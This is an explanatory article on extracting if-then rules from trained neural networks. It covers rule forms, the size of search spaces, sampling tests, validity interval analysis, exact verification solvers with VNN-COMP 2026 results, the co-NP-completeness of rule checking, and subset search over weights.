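# Generating and testing candidate rules in rule extraction from neural networks

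## What is rule extraction, and what does a search for rules consist of?

Rule extraction is the practice of describing a trained neural network by if-then rules that people can read. A network that sorts loan applications or medical records stores what it has learned as many numbers, and nobody can tell from them why it accepts one case and rejects another. But a loan officer can read, check and dispute a rule such as "if the applicant has unpaid debts and no steady income, the network rejects the application". Researchers have looked for ways to extract such rules since the late 1980s. Most of their methods propose a rule, test it against the network, and keep it if it passes. A candidate rule is one that a method has proposed but not yet tested, and much of the difficulty is in finding candidates worth testing.

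### The network and the task

The literature deals mostly with feedforward networks, in which signals run in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs. Each layer consists of units. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias), and passes the total through an activation function. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b therefore computes

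y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The function σ is often the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network needs only one output unit and a threshold, commonly 0.5, to choose between two classes. With more classes, it usually has one output unit for each and chooses the class with the largest output.

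A single unit can illustrate rule extraction. Suppose it has four true-or-false inputs, B, C, D and E, coded as 1 and 0, with weights 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a bias of −3. When only B and C are true, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the output is 0.73, so the unit is on. If E is also true, the total drops to −1 and the output to 0.27, so the unit is off. Checking all 16 possible inputs shows that the unit is on for five of them, which a rule can describe completely without using the weights. The unit is on exactly when at least three of the statements "B", "C", "D" and "not E" are true.

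A complete description of a larger network is usually too long to read, so the extracted rules only approximate the network. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, sets three conditions for extraction. The procedure must leave the network unchanged. It must return rules, or some other symbolic object, whose predictions approximate the network's on the inputs of interest. The result must also have an explicit meaning that people can interpret. The rules are judged against the network even when the network is wrong, so if it rejects sound loan applications, a good set of rules rejects them too. Fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer, is therefore a different measure from accuracy, the share on which the rules give the true label.

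*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) writes a single rule as the formula φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where φ is a condition on the input x and ψ is a condition on the network's output N(x). The rule must hold for every input, so an input that satisfies φ but whose output does not satisfy ψ is a counterexample. For the unit above, "if B and C, then on" has exactly one counterexample, the input where B, C and E are true and D is false. A rule is verified when somebody has proved that it has no counterexamples, which testing a sample of inputs cannot establish.

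### Forms of rule

Each condition in the "if" part is an antecedent, and the simplest rules join antecedents by "and". El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a systematic review of the field, give a conjunctive rule of this kind for true-or-false inputs:

IF x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₅ THEN class o₁

Inputs that the rule leaves out, here x₃ and x₄, may take any value. When inputs are numbers, the antecedents are intervals, as in "if age is between 40 and 60 and income is at most 30,000, then reject". Such a rule is called a box rule because the cases that satisfy it fill a rectangle when there are two inputs, and a box with sides parallel to the axes when there are more.

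The description of the four-input unit is another type of rule, the M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) gives this example for a unit of the same form: "If 3 of {B, C, D, not(E)} then A". Setting M equal to N gives an ordinary conjunction, and setting M to 1 gives conditions joined by "or", so M-of-N rules can express everything the simpler forms can. They can also be much shorter. The rule for this unit replaces four conjunctions of three conditions each, and a 5-of-10 rule replaces 252.

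An oblique rule has antecedents that are linear inequalities over several inputs at once. Setiono and Liu, in *NeuroLinear*, trained a network to recognise heart disease and drew from it, for one group of male patients, the rule

IF C₄ + 21.87·C₁₀ ≤ 124.97 THEN no heart disease

where C₄ and C₁₀ are two continuous measurements, the first running from 94 to 200 in the data and the second from 0 to 6.2. A patient with a C₁₀ of 0 satisfies the rule up to a C₄ of 124.97, while at a C₁₀ of 1 the limit is already down to 103.1. The boundary slopes, and box rules could follow it only in steps, with more rules for finer steps. The price is that a reader must now make sense of a weighted sum.

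Decision trees also count as rule sets, because each path from the root to a leaf is a conjunction of the tests along it. Many rule sets contain a default rule, which gives the answer when no other rule fires. Setiono and Liu's default is that the patient has heart disease.

### How many candidates there are

A conjunction over true-or-false inputs can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ conjunctions. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) gives this count as the size of the search space. Four inputs allow 81 conjunctions. Twenty allow 3,486,784,401, although there are only 1,048,576 possible combinations of input values. Each combination satisfies 2²⁰ conjunctions, so checking every conjunction on every combination it covers takes 4²⁰ comparisons, or about 1.1 trillion, which a computer can still manage. Forty inputs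 would require about 1.2 × 10²⁴ comparisons, and many practical networks have far more than forty inputs.

Richer forms of rule allow even more candidates. Over the same twenty inputs, there are about 46 billion M-of-N rules. For numerical inputs, suppose a method divides each input's range into ten segments and lets a box rule use any unbroken run of them. Each input then has 55 possible intervals, including the full range, so twenty inputs give 55²⁰, or roughly 6 × 10³⁴, possible boxes. These are counts of single rules, but a useful description normally combines several.

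Most candidates are also useless. Of the 81 conjunctions over B, C, D and E, only nine guarantee that the unit is on and 33 that it is off. The other 39 cover some inputs that turn the unit on and some that turn it off. Five of the nine are redundant because they are narrower versions of the other four.

### The three parts of a search

El Mekkaoui and colleagues, following the general theory of rule learning, describe a search by the space of possible rules, the order in which to explore it, and the measure used to evaluate the rules found. The form of rule largely determines the space, and a method can shrink it further, for instance by limiting the number of antecedents or by considering only combinations that occur in the data.

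A search for rules often proceeds in one of two directions. General-to-specific search starts from a rule that covers every input and narrows it until it passes the test. Specific-to-general search starts from a rule that covers a single input and widens it as long as it keeps passing. Some methods combine the two. In either direction, a method may try every possibility, use a heuristic to favour promising candidates, or choose partly at random.

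The review lists precision and information gain among the usual measures of rule quality, and finds two principles behind most of them, consistency (the rule seldom or never errs) and coverage (the share of inputs to which it applies). Both are needed, because a rule that applies to only one input is trivially consistent, while one that applies to all inputs is usually wrong about many. A rule can also have no counterexamples in the data's range because it applies to no inputs there, as happens in the heart-disease example. For two other groups of patients, Setiono and Liu print the same inequality with limits of 90.07 and 53.95. But C₄ is never below 94 in the data and C₁₀ is never below 0, so no patient in that range can satisfy either rule.

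For the four-input unit, the search space is the 81 conjunctions, ordered from general to specific. Each candidate is tested on every possible input it covers, not just those in a data set.

| Candidate rule | Inputs covered (of 16) | Unit is on for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| always on | 16 | 5 (31%) | revise |
| if B, then on | 8 | 4 (50%) | revise |
| if B and C, then on | 4 | 3 (75%) | revise |
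| if B and C and D, then on | 2 | 2 (100%) | keep |

The finished rule covers two of the five inputs that switch the unit on. The search starts again for the other three and ends with four conjunctions. If the search space had consisted of M-of-N rules, one rule would have covered all five inputs.

The search could also run in the other direction, starting from the input in which B, C and D are true and E is false. The rule that lists all four conditions covers only that input. Dropping "not E" produces no counterexample, so the method drops it. Dropping D as well produces one, so D stays, and the result is the same as before. If the search is interrupted, however, dropping conditions leaves a correct but narrow rule, whereas adding them leaves a rule that still has counterexamples.

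El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the name "explore & test" only for methods that run this loop explicitly. Their other categories are methods that fit a simpler model, often a decision tree, to the network's outputs, methods that first rank the inputs by influence, methods that look for the input that maximises the output for a class, and hybrids of these. The distinction is not sharp, because a program that grows a decision tree also tries many possible conditions at each branch, scores them, and keeps the best.

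### Looking inside the network, or only at its answers

The oldest classification still in common use in the field groups methods by what they may inspect in the network. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed it in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) as one of five criteria and called it translucency.

Decompositional methods derive rules from the network's weights or hidden activations. They typically find rules for each hidden unit and output unit separately, then substitute the hidden-unit rules into the output-unit rules until only the network's inputs and outputs remain. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and may query the network by giving it chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches by examining the network's interior but stating their rules directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

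Access to the weights can reduce the number of candidates before any are tested. In the example unit, B has a positive weight, so making B true can never switch the unit off, and a rule for "on" never needs the antecedent "not B". The same reasoning rules out one form of every other input, leaving each input with two options instead of three. This cuts the candidates from 81 to 16 in the example, and from 3.49 billion to about a million for twenty inputs. Towell and Shavlik report that a search of this kind finds five valid rules for their version of the unit and discards one as redundant.

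A pedagogical method has no such shortcut, but it works on any network and on other kinds of model. Decompositional methods usually have to assume that each hidden unit is either on or off and that it stands for something a person could name. El Mekkaoui and colleagues doubt the second assumption in particular, since networks tend to spread one concept over many units and use one unit for many concepts. A pedagogical method can also treat extraction as a learning problem, with the network as a source of labelled examples. Craven and Shavlik took this approach in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* and reported that it was more efficient than conventional search.

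*Bern2Edge* (August 2026), a paper on running networks on small devices, still divides earlier methods into pedagogical and decompositional. It classes TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from queries, as pedagogical, and DeepRED and ECLAIRE, which work through the hidden layers of deep networks, as decompositional.

### From 1988 to the present

El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first rule extraction method to 1988, the year of Stephen Gallant's "connectionist expert systems". Setiono and Liu held that Gallant's system, and an early one by Saito and Nakano, explained particular outcomes of a network but did not extract rules from it. The disagreement is over whether rule extraction includes local methods, which explain the decision on one input, or only global methods, which describe the network's behaviour as a whole. The field has overwhelmingly pursued global methods.

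Much work followed in the 1990s, and Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote *Rule Extraction* after nearly a decade of active research. Output then fell, possibly because interest in neural networks had fallen, and recovered when deep learning made interpretability urgent again. By December 2023 the systematic review had gathered 89 papers with 81 distinct methods, 78 global and three local. The review covered only feedforward networks and rules without degrees of truth. Most of the methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers.

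The best count of more recent work comes from Stan and colleagues, who selected 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025 on symbolic explanation in deep learning. Of these, 79 extract decision trees, knowledge graphs, plain-language explanations or rules from finished networks. The others either build symbolic knowledge into training (71) or combine symbolic and neural parts in one system (123). The number of extraction studies per year rose slightly, from about 12 in 2020–22 to 14 in 2023–25. The review describes extraction as having reached a plateau, with totals of 37 and 35 studies, but the second period stops in the middle of 2025. Extraction's share of the selected studies fell from 37% to 24% between the two periods, as the combined systems multiplied.

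Building symbols into a network from the start is appealing partly for its exactness. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (September 2026) argues that extraction after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", and proposes networks that can be read directly as logical formulas, under certain conditions on their units. "Irreducible" is too strong for networks with true-or-false inputs, because a list with one rule for every combination of input values matches such a network exactly. With twenty inputs, that list has more than a million entries, so in practice the gap comes from requiring a description short enough to read.

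## How is a candidate rule tested against the network?

The test that takes the least computation is to draw inputs that satisfy the rule's "if" part, run the network on them and compare its outputs with the rule's answer. A single disagreement refutes the rule, but if all the answers agree, the test only limits how often the rule can be wrong, and that limit becomes looser the more candidates the search has tried. A proof shows that the rule always matches the network, however many candidates were tried, but it takes more computation, and for some rules nobody can complete one in a reasonable time.

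### Sampling

Call the inputs that satisfy the "if" part the rule's region, and call the share of them on which the network disagrees with the rule its exception rate. Suppose the exception rate is above e. A random input from the region then agrees with the rule with a probability below 1 − e, and m independent inputs all agree with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ. To let such a rule slip through with a probability of at most d, a tester needs enough samples that

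(1 − e)ᵐ ≤ d

When the highest acceptable exception rate, e, and the accepted risk of wrongly passing a rule, d, are both 5%, 59 samples are enough. If the network's output matches the rule on all 59, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the exception rate is at most 5%. Lowering e to 0.1% raises the number of samples to about 3,000. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network or the form of the rule.

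The guarantee holds only for the distribution the samples were drawn from. Sampling uniformly from a box limits the fraction of its volume that can be exceptions, while sampling from a data set limits the fraction of exceptions among cases like those in the data. Sampling from data can also require a very large data set, since getting 3,000 samples for a rule that applies to 1% of the records takes 300,000 records. Most methods therefore generate additional inputs.

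Even if the network disagrees with a rule on only 0.1% of inputs, those inputs can span a wide region. In a box with ten inputs, a smaller box half as wide in every direction fills 1/1,024 of the volume. If the network disagrees with the rule everywhere in that smaller box, there is still about a 5% chance that none of 3,000 uniform samples will land in it.

When inputs are true or false, testing every case a rule covers is sometimes as easy as sampling. A conjunction that fixes eight of twenty inputs leaves twelve free, which makes 4,096 combinations. Running the network on all of them takes little more computation than running it on the 3,000 samples, and it proves or refutes the rule.

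### What a search does to the guarantee

The 5% risk applies to a single rule chosen before sampling. A search that tests 10,000 candidates at d = 5% can accept up to about 500 bad ones on average. If only 100 of the candidates are good, the search could accept all 100 along with 495 bad ones. About five out of six accepted rules would then exceed the limit, even though each passed a test with "95% confidence".

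This is the worst case, in which every bad rule has an exception rate just above the limit. A rule with an exception rate of 1% has almost no chance of passing a test of 3,000 samples. But some searches produce borderline candidates by design. A method that widens a rule for as long as it passes will raise the exception rate to about the lowest the test can detect, and each further widening is then another chance for a bad rule to pass by luck.

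The usual correction divides d by the number of candidates. For 10,000 candidates and an overall risk of 5%, each test may pass a bad rule with probability at most 0.0005%. At e = 0.1%, that takes about 12,200 samples per candidate, roughly four times as many as for a single rule. The increase is modest because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The total is at most 122 million queries, and usually far fewer, since a test can stop at the first counterexample.

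This calculation assumes a fresh sample for each candidate. If a method reuses one sample and uses the results to choose later candidates, it has to correct for every rule it might have proposed. For the 3.49 billion conjunctions over twenty true-or-false input variables, one shared sample of about 25,000 inputs is enough, but the guarantee is weaker. With 95% confidence, every conjunction that agrees with the whole sample is wrong on at most 0.1% of all inputs. A rule that applies to only 0.1% of all inputs could therefore be wrong every time it applies.

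### Looking for counterexamples on purpose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare counterexamples. Anyone who has the network's weights can use projected gradient descent instead. This method starts from an input in the region, computes which small change would most reduce the network's score for the rule's conclusion, makes that change, and repeats, staying inside the region.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen programs for checking neural networks performed on thousands of problems in an annual contest. One group of 1,080 problems is equivalent to testing box rules. Each problem gives a box around several rewordings of one sentence, encoded as 30 numbers, and the program must determine whether a small network puts everything in the box in the positive class. The network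 does not do so in 662 cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, found counterexamples in all 662 by projected gradient descent. SobolBox, which spreads its samples evenly and then optimises from the most promising ones without looking inside the network, found 203 in the 20 seconds allowed for each problem.

Another group of 60 problems contains planted counterexamples that are hard to find by gradient descent. The most successful program found 45 of them, and SuperSimple found none. Even a well-directed search that finds no counterexample is therefore only weak evidence that none exist.

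### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's 1994 paper *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes validity interval analysis, a test that can prove that a rule holds for every input in its region. Thrun used it both to widen narrow rules and to split broad ones. His main example was a network that modelled a robot arm.

The test is to assume that the rule is false and look for a contradiction. For example, the rule could be a box rule for class C, and the network could have sigmoid units and assign an input to C when its single output exceeds a threshold θ.

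1. Attach an interval to every unit. The input units get the intervals in the rule. The output unit gets [0, θ], which is the negated conclusion. All other units get [0, 1], the full range of the sigmoid.
2. Take two neighbouring layers, and run the activation function backwards to turn the later layer's intervals into limits on its weighted sums. For each unit i in the later layer, this gives two linear inequalities, lᵢ ≤ Σₖ wᵢₖxₖ + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ, where the xₖ are the activations in the earlier layer.
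3. In the forward phase, find the smallest and largest weighted sum that each unit in the later layer can have under all these inequalities, and narrow its interval accordingly.
4. In the backward phase, find the smallest and largest activation that each unit in the earlier layer can have, and narrow those intervals too.
5. Repeat for all pairs of layers until the intervals stop changing or the inequalities have no solution.

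Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard way to find the largest and smallest values of a weighted sum under linear inequalities. Each step removes only values that are incompatible with the assumption. If no values are left, no input in the box can produce an output of θ or less, which proves the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking and some values remain, the rule may be true or false.

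The backward phase makes the test considerably stronger than passing intervals forward alone, as a small network shows. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two identical hidden units, h₁ = h₂ = x. Both are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network's output is h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, and the candidate rule is "if x is between 0 and 1, then the output is positive". The rule is true, since the output is always 0.5. But forward intervals allow h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which would give −0.5, so they cannot prove the rule.

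Validity interval analysis adds the assumption that the output is at most 0, which means h₂ is at least h₁ + 0.5. Since both lie between 0 and 1, the backward phase narrows h₁ to [0, 0.5] and h₂ to [0.5, 1]. One layer further back, the first interval requires x ≤ 0.5 and the second requires x ≥ 0.5, so x must be exactly 0.5. The forward phase then sets both h₁ and h₂ to 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5 and contradicts the assumption.

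### A true rule that the analysis misses

A slightly larger network defeats the test. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and three hidden ReLUs whose weighted sums are never negative on this square:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂
h₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1
h₃ = x₁

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ − 0.5. Substituting the inputs shows that it always equals 0.5, so the rule "if both inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is positive" is true.

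On the whole square, h₁ and h₂ range from 0 to 2 and h₃ from 0 to 1. The negated conclusion requires h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2h₃ + 0.5. When h₃ = 1, the right-hand side is 2.5, so either h₁ or h₂ can be as large as 2. When h₁ = h₂ = 0, h₃ can be 0. The constraint therefore doesn't shrink any of the intervals, and the analysis stops without an answer.

The remedy is to cut the square into cells and test each one. Four cells are still too large, but the analysis succeeds with sixteen. In the cell where both inputs are between 0 and 0.25, h₁ starts at [0, 0.5], h₂ at [0.75, 1.25] and h₃ at [0, 0.25]. The negated conclusion gives h₃ ≥ 0.125, h₁ ≤ 0.25 and h₂ ≤ 1. These limits mean that x₁ ≥ 0.125, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.25 and x₁ ≤ x₂. Only the point x₁ = x₂ = 0.125 satisfies all three, and the output there is 0.5, which contradicts the negated conclusion. The other fifteen cells work in the same way.

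Forward intervals need another round of halving before they prove the rule:

| Cells | Side of each cell | Lowest output that forward intervals allow | Validity interval analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.5 | no answer |
| 4 | 1/2 | −1 | no answer |
| 16 | 1/4 | −0.25 | rule proved |
| 64 | 1/8 | 0.125 (rule proved) | not needed |

Sixteen cells are no trouble with two inputs. With twenty inputs, halving every side twice produces 4²⁰ cells, about 1.1 trillion.

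Thrun explained that the analysis can fail to confirm correct rules because linear programming handles one layer of weights at a time, which makes the narrowing overly cautious. In the example, h₁, h₂ and h₃ all rise with x₁, but the inequalities for the output still allow a large h₃ with a small h₁ and h₂ because that relationship belongs to a different layer. He suggested optimising over several layers at once, but warned that efficient non-linear methods might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately.

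### Exact checking by cases

In a ReLU network, all layers can be treated together without loss of accuracy. Once we know which hidden units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and a single linear program over all layers determines whether the rule holds. In the last example, all three units stay on over the whole square, so substitution gives an output of 0.5 and no cells are needed.

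A unit is undecided if its weighted sum can be positive for some inputs in the region and negative for others. With s undecided units, there are up to 2ˢ cases. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that a complete check, one that always reaches an answer, takes 2ˢ times as much computation in the worst case as computing bounds for one case. Exact solvers use three main methods to try to avoid most of the cases.

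Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories combine logical search with arithmetic to look for a counterexample to the rule. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the rule is proved. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) traces the development of these solvers from Reluplex, which extended the simplex algorithm of linear programming to ReLUs, to Marabou and NeuralSAT. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the conflict and skips every later case that contains the same combination.

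Mixed-integer programming represents each undecided unit by a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. If the weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output h of the unit must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ to 1 forces h = z, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. A general-purpose optimiser can then search for the lowest output in the region. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list this formulation among the techniques of α,β-CROWN, which uses it for smaller networks. α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026.

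Most modern solvers use branch and bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the search as a tree in which each node fixes some of the units as on or off. At every node, the solver computes bounds that are valid but may be loose. If the bounds prove the rule for that part of the tree, the solver stops searching there, and otherwise it fixes another unit.

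The bounds come from replacing each undecided unit by straight lines. As *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains, the output of the unit lies between two of them:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The solver picks the value of α from 0 to 1 that gives the best result. Because the lines depend on z, the solver can trace them back through the layers to the inputs, which keeps some of the connections between units that plain intervals lose.

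If x runs from −1 to 1 in the first example and the constant in the output is lowered from 0.5 to 0.25, the output is always 0.25. Both units are undecided, and the lines allow h₁ to be as low as αx and h₂ as high as (x + 1)/2. With the best choice, α = ½, the lower bound on the output is −0.25, which does not prove the rule. One split at x = 0 is enough to prove it, because both units equal x when x is at least 0 and equal 0 when x is negative, so the output is 0.25 in either case. Validity interval analysis can prove this rule in three rounds without a split, so this older method is not simply a weaker version of the newer one.

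A solver can also look for counterexamples. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) tightens the upper and lower limits on the network's minimum output together, using an exact non-linear program to find inputs with low outputs. On two standard sets of images, it came much closer to the true minimum than projected gradient descent did, and it was substantially faster than mixed-integer programming.

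### What the solvers can manage

The 2026 competition roughly indicates the current limits. The table shows how α,β-CROWN performed on six of the competition's groups of problems. Each problem consists of a region and a claim about the network's output in that region.

| Network | Region | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs, 300 hidden units | boxes | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
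| sentence filter, 30 inputs, 128 hidden units | boxes around rewordings | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| safety certificates for control systems, 2–6 inputs | all possible states | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| image classifier with 138 million weights | one picture with some or all pixels slightly changed | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| image classifiers for 100 classes | one picture, slightly changed | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
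| image classifiers trained to be provably robust | one picture, slightly changed | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |

Checking the aircraft networks has become much faster. The first attempts took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three programs now settle all 186 problems, many in about two seconds. With 300 hidden units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the programs determine the state of most units early or find that it doesn't matter.

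The largest network in the table has no unsettled cases, so the number of weights does not determine how hard a problem is. The width of the region matters more. All the image problems concern small changes to one picture, whereas a rule that describes a network's general behaviour has to cover many different inputs. In the table, only networks with at most six inputs have regions that wide.

The organiser deliberately made the last row difficult. To select its 60 problems, the organiser ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to settle 5% of them overall, and over 14% for one of the six networks. Eighteen of the 60 come from these failures, so the 37% left unsettled in the competition is higher than the rate at which such checks usually fail.

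Proof times add up when a search produces many candidates. At two seconds each, 10,000 candidates take about five and a half hours. At 116 seconds each, the limit for the aircraft problems, they would take more than thirteen days. It makes sense to run fast tests first and attempt proofs only for the candidates that pass. Several of the competing programs do this, starting with a quick search for counterexamples. A proof needs no correction for the number of candidates, because it remains valid however many other rules are tested.

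A proof's validity depends on the solver being correct. Out of 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The second-placed program, written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months, had none. Errors are easy to detect when another program finds a counterexample to a reported proof, but otherwise they may go unnoticed. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a more complex type of network, while no other program proved more than 123. The proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples beforehand, so the competition could not expose a false proof there. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its perfect score deserves little trust.

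Rounding also complicates testing. Many solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers run networks with limited precision, so a verified rule has usually been verified for an idealised version of the network. An input very close to the boundary between two classes can be a counterexample in exact arithmetic but not when the network is run, or the reverse. For 2026 the organisers fixed the software version on which a counterexample had to work, so the verdicts are repeatable but still depend on the software.

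### Why some rules are hard to check

Faster solvers will probably never remove the difficulty entirely. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Adrian Wurm proves that deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete for box rules, oblique rules, M-of-N rules and monotonicity rules. A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, stating, for instance, that raising one measurement and lowering another can never take an input out of a given class.

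A problem belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. The evidence against a rule is a list of which units are on and which of the rule's conditions hold. Checking it leaves only a system of linear inequalities to solve, as at the end of a branch in branch and bound. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only as a fixed power of their size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

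The proof turns a famous hard problem, 3SAT, into a question about a rule. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. Wurm builds a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Let f be the function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative ones to 0 and lowers those above 1 to 1. A few ReLUs can compute it. The network then works as follows:

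- For each input x, one unit computes f(2x − 1), which stands for "true", and another computes f(1 − 2x), which stands for "false". At least one of the two is always 0.
- For each clause, a unit adds up the three matching values and applies f. It can reach 1 only if at least one of the three is positive.
- The output unit adds up the values of all q clauses and subtracts q − 1. The result reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1.

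The candidate rule is "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1". It is true exactly when the 3SAT formula cannot be satisfied. A quick method for checking box rules would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly. The result extends to oblique and M-of-N rules, because box rules are special cases of both.

The construction also shows that sampling can miss a false rule. For example, take the clauses "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or not r". The inputs 1, 0 and 0 give both clauses the value 1, so the output is 1 and the rule is false. But for both clauses to reach 1, two of the inputs must lie on one side of 0.5 and the third on the other, and the third must be exactly 0 or 1. All the counterexamples therefore lie on the faces of the cube and have no volume. Uniform sampling would find none, however long it ran, and the resulting exception rate of 0% would be correct even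 though the rule is false.

The competition now uses formulas of this kind to test the solvers. One group of problems encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half are satisfiable, and the correct answers are known. Four solvers got all 100 right, and SuperSimple got 65 right and 14 wrong. Co-NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, and many problems of moderate size are still manageable.

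Monotonicity rules require one more step because a counterexample consists of two inputs. Wurm places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network, which turns the claim into an oblique rule. In 2026 the competition's standard format was extended to express properties that involve several runs of the same network, and one group of problems included 50 monotonicity properties for the aircraft networks. All 50 were false, and four programs found a counterexample to every one, but Ladner and colleagues do not explain how the proposers chose the properties.

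Wurm also examines whether a finished set of rules, rather than a single candidate, contradicts itself or leaves some outputs undetermined. Three decades before Wurm, Thrun had proved extracted rules correct for networks with sigmoid units, which Wurm's results do not cover. Wurm overlooks this work when he writes that, to his knowledge, "no attempt in verification was made until now".

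## How do a network's weights and hidden units suggest rules?

The earliest extraction methods took their candidate rules from the weights, one unit at a time. They treated each unit as a switch that turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, the negative of its bias. Simple arithmetic on the weights of such a unit both produces candidate rules and proves them. Later methods fit rules to the activations of the hidden units instead, and some recent ones change how the network is trained so that its units are easier to interpret.

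### Treating units as switches

If every unit is either on or off, with an activation close to 1 or 0, a link carries either its full weight or nothing. A unit with n incoming links can then receive at most 2ⁿ different total inputs.

The assumption fails when hidden units take values in between. Suppose an output unit has a threshold of 3 and receives links of weight 2 from two hidden units. If both hidden units are on, the total should be 4, which suggests the rule "if both hidden units are on, then the output is on". But if each hidden unit has an activation of only 0.7, the total is 2.8 and the output stays off. Towell and Shavlik point out that a steeper sigmoid makes the assumption nearly true. They multiply the sigmoid's argument by a factor s:

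σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢᶻ)

A hidden unit whose total exceeds its threshold by 0.85 has an activation of 0.70 when the steepness s of its activation function is 1, and 0.99 when s is 5. With the steeper function, the output unit receives 3.94 and turns on, as the rule predicts. The original network left the output off for the same input, so the rule's prediction for this input is correct only for the slightly modified network.

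A rule about a hidden unit also needs a name for whatever the unit detects. Towell and Shavlik take these names from KBANN, a program that builds a network from rules experts have already written. Each rule becomes a unit with a few heavily weighted links, and KBANN adds many lightly weighted links so that training can correct the experts' rules. Towell and Shavlik assume that the units keep their meanings during training, and they found that this was usually true in the networks they examined. Saito and Nakano, who published one of the first extraction methods in 1988, had no names for their hidden units and wrote rules that linked inputs directly to outputs.

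### Searching for sets of links

Saito and Nakano's method and a similar one that Fu published in 1991 are forms of subset search. Subset search looks for sets of incoming links that are enough to turn a unit on, whatever values the other links carry.

The example unit has weights 2, 2, 2 and −2 and a threshold of 3. The signs of the weights leave B, C, D and "not E" as the possible antecedents. The total is −2 if none of them holds, and each one that holds adds 2, so a set of k antecedents guarantees a total of at least 2k − 2.

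| Antecedents in the set | Number of sets | Guaranteed total | Above the threshold of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | no |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | yes, but redundant |

Of the five valid conjunctions, the search keeps the four with three antecedents, which together are equivalent to "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". The arithmetic also proves these rules for the unit, so there is no need to run the network on any input. The proof extends to the whole network only if the hidden units really behave as switches.

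A unit with n links has 2ⁿ possible sets of links. One of the networks that Towell and Shavlik studied has 228 inputs, so a unit connected to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets.

Saito and Nakano limited their rules to four antecedents, which leaves about 112 million possible sets for 228 links. They still extracted more than 400 rules for one of the 23 output units in their network. A limit can also exclude the rules that matter. In one of Towell and Shavlik's tasks, the lowest safe limit could have required checking more than 100,000 sets.

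They therefore wrote their own version of subset search, called SUBSET, which applies branch and bound to sets of links. The program builds each set one link at a time. It abandons a set if adding all the remaining links would still leave it below the threshold, and it stops extending a set once it passes the threshold, because any larger set would be redundant.

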